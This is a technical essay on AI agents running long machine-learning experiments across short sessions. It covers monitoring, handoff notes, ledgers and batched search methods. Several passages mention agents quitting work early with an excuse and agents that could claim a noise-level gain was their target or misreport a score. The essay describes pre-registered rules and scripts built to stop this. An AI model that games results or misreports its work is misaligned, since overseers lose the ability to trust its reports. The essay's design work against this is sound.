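The dry run can test more than whether the code crashes. Zhang's very short trial can expose a missing import or two layers with mismatched dimensions. The LinkedIn system runs 30 steps on one GPU and checks that the loss falls, that corrections reach the whole model and that the model's outputs aren't nearly constant. It also flags an unusually low starting loss, which could mean that the answers have leaked into the inputs. These checks catch some programs that run without crashing but learn nothing, though half a minute of training can't reveal a fault like SmolLM3's, which took a trillion tokens to become visible.

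*ReLiveGym* (2026), a test of agents over weeks of replayed real events, compares two ways to decide when the agent should wake. In one, the agent sleeps for a length of time it chooses. In the other, it writes a small watcher program, which can run checks using the agent's own tools and wakes the agent when certain conditions are met.

Sleeping for a fixed time is simple but can waste many hours. If the agent sleeps for eight hours and the run crashes after ten minutes, the GPU sits idle for nearly eight hours. A script can avoid this by polling frequently, with little overhead. If it checks every 15 minutes, it detects the end of a run seven and a half minutes late on average. Over the 84 four-hour runs in the earlier example, the delay adds up to ten and a half hours, or about 3% of the two weeks. Waking the agent on an event removes even that delay, but if the process that sends the event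 fails, the agent never wakes.

A training run must not depend on the agent supervising it, and a missing status message must alert someone. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes a camera system that photographs developing fruit flies for weeks, with an AI agent to help run it. During development, someone working on an unrelated dashboard stopped a video service that the camera loop depended on. Nothing restarted the service, and the project lost 51 hours of images before anyone noticed. The researchers then put the camera under separate supervision and had the system regularly send a message that it was still working, so that a missing message would serve as the alarm. In a later 26-day recording, the camera kept running even though the agent was logged out for eleven days.

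Alarms can also go off too easily. In some reinforcement-learning jobs, the GPUs sit idle while the model being trained waits for a tool to respond. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a monitor can misclassify this normal waiting as a failure and restart the job endlessly. A threshold that suits one type of training may therefore be wrong for another, and choosing it is part of designing the experiment.

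### Deep Researcher Agent

Zhang's *Deep Researcher Agent*, released in April 2026, is the plainest working version of this loop. At the start of each cycle, the harness checks for a file containing a human instruction, which takes priority over everything else. The language model reads the project brief, its own log and any instruction, then returns a plan. If the plan is to wait, the harness pauses, then starts another cycle. Otherwise, a "leader" agent passes the work to one of three specialized "worker" agents at a time. The code worker writes the program, does the dry run and launches the job.

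The 15-minute script checks described earlier then take over. When the process ends, the harness passes the latest lines of the training log to the model, which evaluates the result and updates its own log for the next cycle. The workers can't overwrite the model's log. If several cycles in a row produce nothing useful, the harness lengthens the pause between them, up to 30 minutes.

Zhang ran the system on four research projects for more than 30 days, using a Claude Sonnet model, and counted over 500 cycles. The number of experiments is at most that, because the published algorithm also counts cycles in which the agent only waits. Fewer than 3% of the experiments that passed the dry run crashed in training. The most successful project ran more than 200 experiments and improved its main metric by 52% over the starting point, with most of the gain in the first 50 experiments.

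People intervened about once every three to five days, mainly to make large changes of direction, such as switching to another family of architectures. The agent made smaller choices, such as learning rates and regularization (measures that keep a model from memorizing its training data). The deployment is therefore good evidence that an agent working in short sessions can keep a long series of experiments going, but weaker evidence that it can direct the series, because people made many of the most important choices.

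According to the paper, training takes up 90 to 99% of a cycle, but it takes up only eight hours of the 24-hour day that Zhang uses to calculate costs. The figures are compatible because that day contains one cycle followed by about 15 idle hours. However, the day isn't typical, since the projects averaged two to four experiments a day.

The language model also costs more than the average of $0.08 a day that Zhang gives, which covers only planning ($0.05) and reading results ($0.03) for one cycle. Writing and launching the code adds another $0.08, so each cycle costs $0.16. Two to four experiments a day would cost $0.32 to $0.64. The claimed tenfold to twentyfold saving over an agent that polls every five minutes also depends heavily on idle hours, because $0.94 of that agent's $1.60 cost comes from checking for work when nothing is running. Without the idle hours, the saving is about fourfold.

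None of these sums is large compared with the price of a GPU. A more serious problem is that the paper has no controlled comparison of research quality. Nobody ran a random search with 200 tries, which might also have beaten the starting point by a wide margin. Nobody gave the same projects to an agent that watched its runs continuously either, so the results can't show whether ending the session helps or harms the research.

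### How agents behave while they wait

Several tests suggest that agents that stay active during a run can have trouble waiting. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 20 research tasks drawn from published papers, such as designing a reward for reinforcement learning or filtering a dataset. A task could take up to 36 hours, and the agents could start jobs in the background, sleep and collect the output later. On each task's scale, a simple baseline scored near 0 and the reference solution near 80. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 24, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 each about 12, and Kimi-K2 about 5.

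The gap between the top two models, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, came partly from how they handled waiting. GPT-5 scored 60 on building software around a model, well ahead of Sonnet 4's 37, but essentially zero on designing loss functions and rewards, which requires training runs. Wu and colleagues found in the transcripts that GPT-5 went into a rapid loop of actions once training began, and its attempt ended early. Sonnet 4 waited for training to finish. A harness that ends the session after launch would have prevented GPT-5's mistake.

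Another agent mistakenly stopped a training run that needed about 10 more hours, although the agent had 21 hours left. It decided that progress was too slow and looked for something quicker, which led to a worse result. In a third case, an agent started a small job on one GPU, forgot about it, and 55 actions later launched a training run that needed every GPU on the machine. The run failed for lack of memory. An agent that began a new session by listing the jobs in progress would have noticed the small job, so starting a new session could have been safer here than continuing a long one.

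Agents can also wait too long. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark based on real AI research projects, describes an agent that sent more than 55 monitoring messages while the log kept showing the same line, and never realized that training had stalled. Another agent's training run crashed, and its log file stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the file at least six times that evening and noted that the timestamp was stuck, but attributed this to delayed output. A script that compared the file's size with its size an hour earlier would have flagged the problem by 2 p.m.

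These are individual transcripts, with no count of how often each mistake occurred, and the models in *InnovatorBench* date from 2025. Newer models may well be more patient. Still, an agent makes both mistakes, stopping too soon and waiting too long, by repeatedly deciding whether to keep waiting, and a rule written before launch can remove most of those decisions. An agent whose session resumes mid-run could still kill a healthy job, so it helps if the notes list the acceptable reasons for stopping.

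### Alarms that a process check misses

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) separates explicit failures, where an error message identifies the fault, from implicit failures, where nothing does. Checking whether the process is still running catches explicit failures but misses many implicit ones. Zhang's system calls its language-model agent only when the process exits. If the loss climbs to a meaningless value in the first hour of an eight-hour run and the program keeps going, the agent cannot detect the problem until the run ends seven hours later.

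| Fault | What a process check finds | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The program hangs | A live process, perhaps with an idle GPU | A log file that has stopped growing |
| One slow GPU holds back the rest | Nothing wrong | Training speed below the expected range |
| The loss diverges | Nothing wrong | A limit on the loss |
| The model starts from badly chosen weights | Nothing wrong | Scores behind those of an earlier model at the same stage |
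| Test questions are in the training data | Nothing wrong | A search of the data actually in use |
| A safeguard is off by mistake | Nothing wrong | A comparison of active and intended settings |

All of these have happened. Meta had to develop tools to find single GPUs that slowed down thousands of others. Marin's team accidentally turned off its limit on large updates for several thousand steps, shortly before the worst of the instability.

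A run that trains on the wrong data is the hardest to catch because it can look healthy, with the GPUs busy, the log growing and the loss falling. Marin's contaminated run looked like this, and so did SmolLM3's, though its fault was in the weights. Both problems were found when someone compared test scores with a number from outside the run. If that number exists before launch, a script can do part of the comparison. It can use a forecast like the one Marin published, or saved scores from an earlier model, to raise an alarm when a run falls behind, but working out why still takes judgment.

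A language model can also look at the run at every check. *LLMZero* (2026), a system that searches for reinforcement-learning strategies, does this every 15 minutes. The model receives the current run's metrics plotted against those of the best finished run and outputs "continue" or "stop". Across four tasks, it stopped 62% of the runs early and saved an estimated 40 to 60% of the GPU time. Contrary to Zhang's claim, a language model can be useful during training, and it needn't cost much. At Zhang's estimate of about half a cent per call, 32 checks over eight hours would come to 17 cents, though plots would raise the price. Some of the stopped runs might have overtaken the best run later, and the only way to find out is to let a sample of them finish.

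Language models seem less useful for predicting that a run is about to fail. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested this on runs that included 358 failures. Each monitor saw a stretch of a run's records and estimated the chance of failure. The score is the probability that a monitor gives a failing run a higher estimate than a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 0.73 when it saw the latest records, which ended shortly before the failure. Scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.56 when monitors saw only the settings or the first tenth of the run. Adding a language model's estimate to ordinary statistics of the curves raised the score by less than 0.02, a difference that could easily be chance. The models also cited the run's settings more often in false alarms than in correct ones, so they may have been reacting to choices that only looked risky.

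A loss spike may leave no time to consult a model. *K2-Horizon* found that the gradient norm gives a warning only in the last ten steps before a spike, which would usually fall between two 15-minute checks. The training program itself therefore has to respond, by skipping the update or by stopping and keeping the last good checkpoint. Once the run has stopped, the agent can wake and take as long as it needs to work out what went wrong.

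## What the notes must carry from one session to the next

An agent that resumes work after a run can learn what happened from the log and the scores, but it can learn why the run was done only from the notes. The notes are good enough if reading the rest of the project's history would never lead the agent to a better next step.

### When notes can replace the history

Number the judgments in a project 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *t* stand for any one of them. An agent that relies on notes follows two rules:

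- Update rule: *n*ₜ = *u*(*n*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)
- Policy: *a*ₜ = π(*n*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ₋₁ is the agent's last action, such as launching a run, and *o*ₜ is what it returned, such as a log and scores. The update rule *u* combines these with the old notes, *n*ₜ₋₁, to produce new notes, *n*ₜ. The policy π picks the next action, *a*ₜ, based only on the new notes.

Let *h*ₜ be the full history, meaning every action and observation so far. Let *Q*(*h*ₜ, *a*) be the expected value of the project's outcome if the agent takes action *a* after that history and chooses well from then on. The notes are sufficient if, for every history that could arise,

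*Q*(*h*ₜ, π(*n*ₜ)) = the maximum of *Q*(*h*ₜ, *a*) over all actions *a*

In words, the agent with the notes does as well as an agent that knows everything that happened.

The idea comes from the theory of decisions under partial information. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a sufficient summary by an update function of this form. The usual condition is a little stronger than the one above, because it requires the summary to predict costs and future observations as accurately as the full history does. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) restates the theorem that a decision-maker with such a summary loses nothing by forgetting the rest of the history. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), applies the same standard to language-model agents.

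The condition has to hold for later choices too. Leaving out a failed run may make no difference this week but cause trouble next month, when the agent thinks of the same run again. Since each set of notes is written from the previous set, anything the agent drops is gone unless a later session goes back to the original files.

Sufficient notes can be very short. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, treat two histories as equivalent if they call for the same response to everything that might happen next. In their example, an agent could have explored a software bug in six ways, but the only remaining questions are which file to edit and which of two date formats to return. The six histories lead to four different answers, so two bits are enough for the next session. The full history is always sufficient, but as *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM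 Agents* (2026) points out, it is completely unselective, and the agent has to find the useful parts again at every step.

We can test notes against this definition by giving one agent the notes and another the full history, then comparing what they do. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, did this with six models on 739 synthetic tasks that another model had begun. Depending on the model, agents met every requirement on 28 to 45% of tasks with a transcript of the most recent work, 37 to 52% with structured notes of the same length, and 42 to 58% with the full history. Every model did better with the notes than with the transcript, but 2 to 11 percentage points worse than with the full history. An older model, GPT-4.1, wrote the notes, so a better writer might close some of that gap.

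Even when given all the information, most of the models failed at least one requirement on nearly half the tasks, so missing information can't be the only problem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, use a small example to separate what the notes omit from what the reader fails to use. One project may or may not be complete, a second may or may not have a valid audit receipt, and a joint release needs both. Knowing the full history reduces the expected loss from bad decisions by 3/8. Notes that record the first project's status but omit the receipt could reduce it by 1/8, but a reader that falls back on a default plan whenever a record is missing gets no benefit from them. Better notes would close the gap between 1/8 and 3/8, but getting the 1/8 from the existing notes takes a better reader.

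### Why a checkpoint is not enough

A checkpoint is sufficient for resuming a training program because the next step depends on the earlier ones only through the weights, the optimizer's state and the program's place in the data.

The experimenter's next decision depends on information that the checkpoint doesn't contain. Suppose two people have identical checkpoints from runs with the same learning rate, but one chose the rate after comparing five alternatives and the other copied a default. If the result is poor, the first should probably change something else, while the second should try another learning rate.

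Marin's team started two of its fixes from the same step-80,000 weights. When it started the second, it knew which other fixes had failed, but the weights didn't record that. Similarly, a settings file or a history of code changes records what someone changed, but not necessarily why.

### What each kind of note prevents

| Note | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A brief stating the goal and limits of the project | The work drifts toward whatever the last few sessions found interesting |
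| A record of every run, including failures | A new session repeats a failed run |
| A list of jobs still pending | A new session launches the same job twice |
| Predictions and decision rules from before the results | The agent finds a reason to call any result a success |
| The conditions under which a finding held | The agent applies a setting where it doesn't work |

Zhang freezes the brief, which holds the agent's standing instructions, while Mishra-Sharma lets the agent edit it as it learns. Editing lets the agent add useful lessons, but one mistaken edit affects every later session.

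A record of a failure is most useful when it includes the reason. Mishra-Sharma's sample entry records that a numerical solver failed because the system of equations was "too stiff", and names the replacement. That reason rules out a whole class of similar solvers, not just the one that failed. Software can enforce a simpler record of which recipes have already run. *ATTUNE* (2026), by Fan, Wang and colleagues, describes a system at Amazon in which an agent looks for faster ways to run large-model training. The system's launcher rejects any recipe that has already run, so the agent has to diagnose a failure and change something before trying again.

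If a session crashes after submitting a job but before recording it, the next session may submit the job again. It is safer to write down a unique job name before submitting, so that the next session can search the queue for it. Li and colleagues tested a similar situation with a simulated order service, where the model had to recognize that an earlier agent had already updated an address and not update it again. With structured notes, five of the six models met more than 90% of the requirements on tasks of this type. Research notes have more in common with the study's tasks about unfinished coding work, in which the model had to keep track of test results, failed attempts and working hypotheses. Scores on those tasks were lower, at 67 to 89%.

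Before each launch, Fan and colleagues' agent must state a hypothesis about which bottleneck the change should reduce, how, and by how much. A separate script counts a gain only if it exceeds a noise band, normally 3%, set before the search began. The agent therefore can't see a 2% gain and then claim that 2% was its target.

One of their campaigns shows why notes should record the conditions under which a finding held. The model had many specialized parts, called experts, spread over several GPUs. The agent rearranged the experts to keep traffic between them inside single machines, found no change in speed, and concluded that their placement didn't matter. Three launches later, it had a layout that was 47% faster than the original. When it returned to the old placement and a shallower division of the model, speed fell by about 38%. The agent concluded that the slowness of the original layout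 had hidden the delay caused by traffic between machines. Its earlier conclusion about placement was reasonable given the first result, but didn't apply to the faster layout.

Errors of this kind build up when agents write general lessons. Fan and colleagues checked 155 lessons from earlier campaigns against the campaigns' own records:

| Verdict | Lessons |
|---|---|
| Correct and general | 71 |
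| Needed rewriting in a general form | 34 |
| Wrong | 31 |
| No supporting record | 11 |
| Rested on one model or campaign | 8 |

One later campaign followed a wrong lesson and never reached the best layout. Each new lesson must now list the runs and workload it is based on, and a person reviews it before it enters the shared catalog.

### An entry for a run submitted on Monday

Here is an invented entry for a run that takes a little over two days. The project's goal is to make a small language model better at arithmetic without making it worse at reading.

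| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 31, submitted Monday 16:40 as job 48213, due to finish Wednesday night |
| Question | Does doubling the share of mathematics in the training data, from 10% to 20%, improve arithmetic? |
| Change | Data mixture only; all else as in run 27, the baseline (arithmetic 41.0, reading 63.5) |
| Reason | Run 27 failed mostly on problems with several steps, and the added texts work through such problems |
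| Earlier attempts | Run 29, 40% mathematics: arithmetic 45.2, reading 59.1, too much damage to reading. Run 30, 20% mathematics at twice the learning rate: diverged at step 6,000, probably because of the learning rate |
| Prediction | Arithmetic 43 to 45, reading down by less than 1 point |
| Decision rule | Repeats of run 27 with new random seeds scored 40.1 and 41.9. If reading is below 62.5 or arithmetic below 40, reject. Otherwise adopt at 43 or more, and run two more seeds below that |
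| Pending | Evaluation job 48219 starts by itself when training ends; don't submit another |
| Stop early only if | The loss stays above 4 for 500 steps, or the log stops growing for an hour |
| Holds for | The 1-billion-parameter model and version 2 of the arithmetic test |

On Thursday morning, a fresh session finds that the run has finished with an arithmetic score of 42.1 and a reading score of 63.1. It can see that the prediction was too optimistic and that the result falls in the range that calls for more seeds, so it submits two repeats, writes an entry for each and stops. The session might take five minutes.

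It also can't tell from the entry whether the mixture would help a larger model. The entry has only the scores, so to find out whether run 29 damaged reading because there was too much mathematics or because the added texts were badly written, it would have to open that run's saved outputs. If both repeats come back at 41, it can't use the entry alone to choose between another mixture and a different approach, because that choice depends on the brief and on what else the project has tried.

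If the notes omit the decision rule and the two repeat scores in it, the agent in the Thursday session has only a new score of 42.1, an old score of 41.0 and a prediction that the score would rise. It adopts the mixture. Suppose the mixture does nothing and the true average is still about 41. The next change adds a full point and scores about 42, but the agent rejects it because that is slightly below the recorded baseline of 42.1.

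Deleting the pending job instead would lead to one duplicate evaluation, perhaps half an hour of computing. If space is short, the fields that guide interpretation should take priority, because they prevent the errors that propagate.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested deletions like this on real agents. They let 13 agents explore a simulated island for 30 hours each, with their written files as their only lasting memory. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its files, the number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, and its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Another agent falsely believed that it should stack blocks by throwing them instead of placing them. When they erased this belief from its files, its towers got taller.

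Mehrotra and colleagues ran the opposite test on four models, withholding a result that a later step needed and then restoring it. Accuracy on the affected steps was 11% with nothing added, 0% with irrelevant text of the same length and 100% with the missing result. This evidence is very clear, though the task only required the model to recall a stored value.

### Dropping old entries or keeping them all

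Zhang's system keeps the notes small by deleting the oldest key results when their list passes 1,200 characters and keeping only the 15 most recent decisions. The agent's log grew from 312 characters on the first day to 1,834 after a week and 1,978 after a month, just under its limit of 2,000. By then the project was completing about four cycles a day, so if each cycle produced one decision, the 15 saved decisions covered about the last four days.

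Zhang describes the deleted material as routine, but the software chooses what to delete by age, regardless of importance. A failed approach from the first week disappears from the log even if it is still the best reason not to try something. Nobody tested how the deletions affected later work. Mehrotra and colleagues show that the choice of rule can greatly affect performance. In one of their tasks, later steps could need any of the last 16 results, and the memory had room for exactly 16. Keeping the latest 16 gave a score of 0.93, while dropping the least recently used gave 0.41. Deleting by age suited that task because the researchers had built it so that older results were never needed, which few research projects can guarantee.

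Fan and colleagues record every run in a ledger. Each run has one row with its recipe, diagnosis, verdict and GPU-hours, and neither the agent nor the software ever rewrites a row. A new session can rebuild the campaign from the ledger and continue. Ordinary scripts record the measurements and determine which recipe is in the lead, so the agent can't promote a recipe by getting its score wrong.

The system raised training speed by 164% on one large model and 34% on another, beating the other methods that Fan and colleagues tried. These results don't show that the ledger helped, because none of their ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) removed it. The campaigns were also short, averaging 13 launches on the first model and 8 on the second, so there was little to forget. For a campaign with 1,252 completed runs, like the one in *MLE Agents*, a ledger with 300 characters a row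 would come to about 375,000 characters, or 75 times Zhang's whole memory. A session would have to search it instead of reading it through.

### What it costs to reread everything

Jabbarvaziri (2026), in *Remember, Don't Re-read*, compared a stateless agent, which kept nothing of its own and reread the complete history at every step, with a stateful agent, which received a short summary. The summary contained the best result so far, the last five attempts and some notes on strategy. In the code task, the notes also listed failed approaches. The stateful agent could also see its 20 most recent messages.

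| | Full history (stateless) | Short summary (stateful) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a classifier, 15 steps: tokens | 24,465 | 2,492 |
| Tuning a classifier: best score | 0.764 | 0.779 |
| Speeding up a program, 40 steps: tokens | 1,275,309 | 626,702 |
| Speeding up a program: best speedup | 1.87 times | 1.91 times |
| Speeding up a program: failed steps | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The total amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of steps, since each step adds to what every later step must read. The saving should therefore keep growing in longer projects. The tenfold saving on the first task looks too large, though. The stateful agent supposedly read about 100 tokens per step, but the stateless agent's prompt grew by about 85 tokens per attempt, so a summary of five attempts should have exceeded 400 tokens. The twofold saving on the second task is easier to believe.

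The two agents did about equally well, but these tasks barely tested memory. In a sample prompt from step 25 of the second task, the best program was still the one from step 6, so an agent could have forgotten most of the steps in between without losing much. Jabbarvaziri used one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and three random seeds per task. The comparison shows that a short summary can be enough when each attempt gets an immediate, reliable score. It doesn't cover the harder case, in which an early result changes the meaning of a later one.

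### Clearing the context every hour

Cloos and colleagues cleared their agents' sessions every hour for a different reason. Their coding assistant already summarized its own conversation when it grew too long, but after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops, where an agent might answer each automatic request to continue with a single dot. Clearing the sessions helped.

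Five minutes before each reset, the software told the agent to update its files. The agent began the next session with its full file of general knowledge and a one-line summary of each past event, and it could look up the details on disk. The notes carried skills across the resets. In a later one-hour test, agents with 30 hours of notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents with blank files.

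The finding about idleness comes from setting up the system, not from a controlled comparison, and the agents were not doing machine-learning research. They had no assigned task, which may have made it easier to stop. But Mishra-Sharma reports a milder version of the problem in scientific programming, where agents sometimes find an excuse to quit before finishing the work. So a fresh start can do more than save space, even for models that can work in one long session.

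### What resists being written down

Agents have the most trouble handing over what they haven't yet worked out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive worlds, each with hidden rules that could be explained in 300 characters. In one setup, a single agent made eight attempts at a world and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents made one attempt each, and each passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. All six models learned less in the chain. The notes failed to carry between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history, and after eight attempts the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four.

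Liu then varied one thing at a time. Changing the agent caused no loss if the new one received the complete record. Limiting the notes to 300 characters caused some loss, and writing each note from the previous note caused the most. Letting the writer reread the record of all earlier attempts, with notes of the same length, recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was greatest. For one model, it also raised the share of a world's rules that appeared in the notes from 24% to 47%.

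In the notation above, the chain uses *n*ₜ = *u*(*n*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), and the better method replaces this with *n*ₜ = *w*(*h*ₜ), where *w* writes new notes from the whole history. The policy can still read only the short notes. The difference matters when a pattern shows up only across several runs, as with the failed fixes in the Marin run. With the chain, if four sessions each turn up one small oddity that seems too minor to record, the notes for the fifth session contain no trace of the pattern.

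Better instructions don't solve this. Liu told the writers to include evidence, to revise the note they had inherited, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, but none of these changed much. Cloos and colleagues' agents had a place for unproven ideas and were told to label each one as a hypothesis and state what would confirm or refute it, but some still recorded false beliefs as facts. A place for suspicions is useful, but writers can only record the suspicions they notice. Longer notes did help in Liu's experiment, because they had room for raw observations whose meaning wasn't clear yet.

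Tacit impressions may be less of a problem for a language model than for a person. A researcher who has watched fifty training runs may sense that something is wrong with the next one without being able to say why. A model's impressions come from its weights and the text in its context window, so the same model can form much the same impression by rereading that text. This requires keeping the text, and rereading it takes more compute as it grows.

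Some agents already reread a great deal. In ten rounds of improving the software around a model, the agent in *Meta-Harness* (2026) opened a median of 82 files per round. About 40% were raw records of earlier attempts, and only 6% were summaries of scores. These figures don't measure whether the reading helped, but Fan and colleagues have weak evidence that it can. Their agent improved training speed by 88% on one model when it could read logs and performance traces, and by 73% when it saw only scores and whether each run had succeeded. On a second model the figures were 49% and 48%. With five campaigns in each group, both differences could be due to chance.

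An agent may also stop rereading too soon. In 88 trials by Mehrotra and colleagues, a model had to reconstruct a missing result by retrieving the earlier results behind it. It succeeded in 69 trials, always with the fewest possible reads. In the other 19, it stopped before retrieving everything it needed.

If an evaluation program stores only a final score, later sessions can't look at the answers behind it. The agent has to run the evaluation again, which might take half an hour, and if the checkpoint is gone, it has to repeat the training run first. It is usually worth saving sample outputs and a few intermediate checkpoints before anyone knows what they will be useful for.

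## How to need fewer dependent rounds

A project's serial decision depth, the longest chain of judgments in which each depends on the one before, is set partly by the question and partly by the method used to answer it. Hugging Face's playbook advises testing one change at a time, each against the latest baseline. For four changes, that takes five runs, including the baseline, and four successive readings of the results. An experimenter could instead train all 16 combinations at once and read the results together. This uses about three times as much compute but needs only one reading, and it also shows which changes help only in combination.

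Some chains can't be shortened like this. In the bug-fixing project, for example, nobody could have listed "correct the Python installation" beforehand. But much machine-learning work consists of choosing among options that someone can list on the first day.

### Sixty-four settings in three readings

Suppose an experimenter has 64 candidate settings, and a full training run takes 64 hours on one processor. Trying the settings one at a time takes up to 171 days, and the experimenter reads results up to 64 times. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) calls methods that choose each setting from earlier results "inherently sequential". Training all 64 settings at once requires reading results once, but it takes 64 processors and 4,096 processor-hours.

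Successive halving is much cheaper. The experimenter trains every candidate briefly, drops the worst, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied the method to training settings and dropped half the candidates each time. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, suggest keeping only a third or a quarter, which takes fewer rounds. Keeping a quarter of the 64 works like this:

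| Round | Settings | Each trained to | New processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 hour | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 hours | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 hours | 48 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 hours | 48 |

Choosing the winner takes three readings, and the search uses 208 processor-hours in total, about 5% of what training everything in full would use. With 64 processors, the search takes 64 hours, the same as one full run, because the survivors resume from their checkpoints.

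A script can handle the three readings by applying the rule "keep the best quarter", which leaves the experimenter with two judgments, designing the search and interpreting its result. Software can also cut the time lost between rounds. In the basic method, every machine waits for the slowest run in the round. Li and Jamieson's 2018 version instead promotes a setting as soon as it ranks high enough among the results so far. This promotes some settings by mistake, roughly the square root of the number tried in the first round, but *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that it often does significantly better in practice.

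A search can lose surprisingly little by giving up sequential choice. *Hyperband* compared a form of successive halving with methods that use past results to choose each new setting. On one set of images, successive halving found good settings more than ten times as fast. On another set, a sequential method that also stopped poor runs early did better, so learning from earlier results can still be worth the extra rounds.

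### When early results mislead

Successive halving works only if a setting's early results predict its final ones. Suppose two settings would finish with losses of 2.30 and 2.34. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that an early reading is sure to rank them correctly once each loss is within 0.02, half the gap, of its final value. But nobody knows how far a partly trained model is from its final loss. A setting that looks poor may just be improving slowly, so an early reading cannot prove that the leader is best.

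In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) measured how often successive halving discards a model that starts slowly but would finish best. They trained hundreds of models to predict clicks on advertisements, then simulated successive halving on random groups of 256. It sometimes discarded the best model when it kept only a few finalists, but found the best model in all 100 trials when it kept at least 32. Predicting the rest of each learning curve also helped, but the predictor needed some fully trained models to learn from, and using the same compute for more finalists worked better. Stopping at 32 finalists also takes only three halvings, compared with eight to get from 256 models to one.

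Successive halving works better when learning curves rarely cross. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) studied mostly traditional learning methods on tabular data, giving each method more data in each round. Successive halving nearly always picked the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often with five whose curves crossed frequently.

The learning-rate schedule is a common reason for loss curves to cross in language-model training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives. The loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so a comparison made before the end could favor the wrong one. The best optimizer also depended on the amount of data. Muon led in the shorter runs,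 but Soap and Kron overtook it when the models trained on at least eight times the usual amount of data for their size. A short trial, even if it ranks optimizers correctly for short runs, may therefore not identify the best one for a long run.

A half-finished run is also a poor substitute for a finished short one. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained for 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently scored lower, partly because the learning rate hadn't yet come down. An agent that compares scores from the middle of a long run with those of a completed short run could easily stop a good run by mistake.

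Sometimes the leading candidates are too close to separate. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) used successive halving to choose training recipes for models that play the video game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. The smaller model started with eight recipes, and the last two differed in loss by only 0.000026, about as much as the score varied when the team evaluated the same weights twice. The winner then got worse with further training. The team restarted both finalists from the beginning, and the lead switched between them several times. The team finally chose the runner-up, which a script that kept only the leader would have discarded, because it reached a slightly lower loss and stayed stable for longer.

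*Hyperband* hedges against these risks by running several versions of successive halving. In its standard example, one version starts 81 settings with one unit of training each, another starts 27 with three units each, and so on down to a version that trains five settings in full without dropping any. The full set takes about five times as much training as one version. The versions are independent, so with enough machines they can run in parallel and add no rounds.

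### How few batches are enough

Bandit theory gives a more general answer to how many rounds a search needs. A bandit problem has a set of options called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In each trial, the player picks an arm and receives a random reward with that average. In a batched bandit problem, the player must choose a whole batch of trials before seeing any of their results.

The usual measure of failure is regret, the expected reward lost by not picking the best arm every time. If *T* is the number of trials, μ* the best arm's average reward and μ(*t*) the average of the arm picked at trial *t*, then

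regret = *T*μ* − the expected sum of μ(*t*) over all trials

With two arms, the expected regret is the gap between their averages times the expected number of trials spent on the worse one. A large gap is easy to detect, and a tiny one adds little regret even if it goes undetected. The worst case is a gap of around 1/√*T*, which is barely detectable in *T* trials. Failing to detect it adds up to about *T* × 1/√*T* = √*T* of regret, and even a player who sees every result immediately can't improve on that worst-case rate.

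Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, worked out how close a player with two arms and only *M* batches can come. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to *K* arms. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is

√*K* × *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*))

The exponent falls very quickly towards one half. The last column below omits constants, logarithms and the factor for the number of arms, so it is useful only for comparing rows.

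| Batches | Exponent | Regret scale for 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 116 |
| 10,000 (one trial each) | about 1/2 | 100 |

The number of batches needed to match the fully sequential rate grows only as log log *T*, which is about four for a million trials. Gao and colleagues prove that this order of growth is necessary. If the player instead wants the much lower regret possible when the gaps are large, the number of batches has to grow roughly as log *T*. Choosing the batch sizes along the way, instead of fixing them at the start, makes essentially no difference to either result.

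Batch sizes matter, though, and the first batch should be small because the player knows least when choosing it. With three batches and 10,000 trials, Perchet and colleagues' best plan has the player check the results after roughly 200 trials and again after roughly 2,500. With three equal batches, the player would run 3,333 trials before learning anything, half of them on the worse arm.

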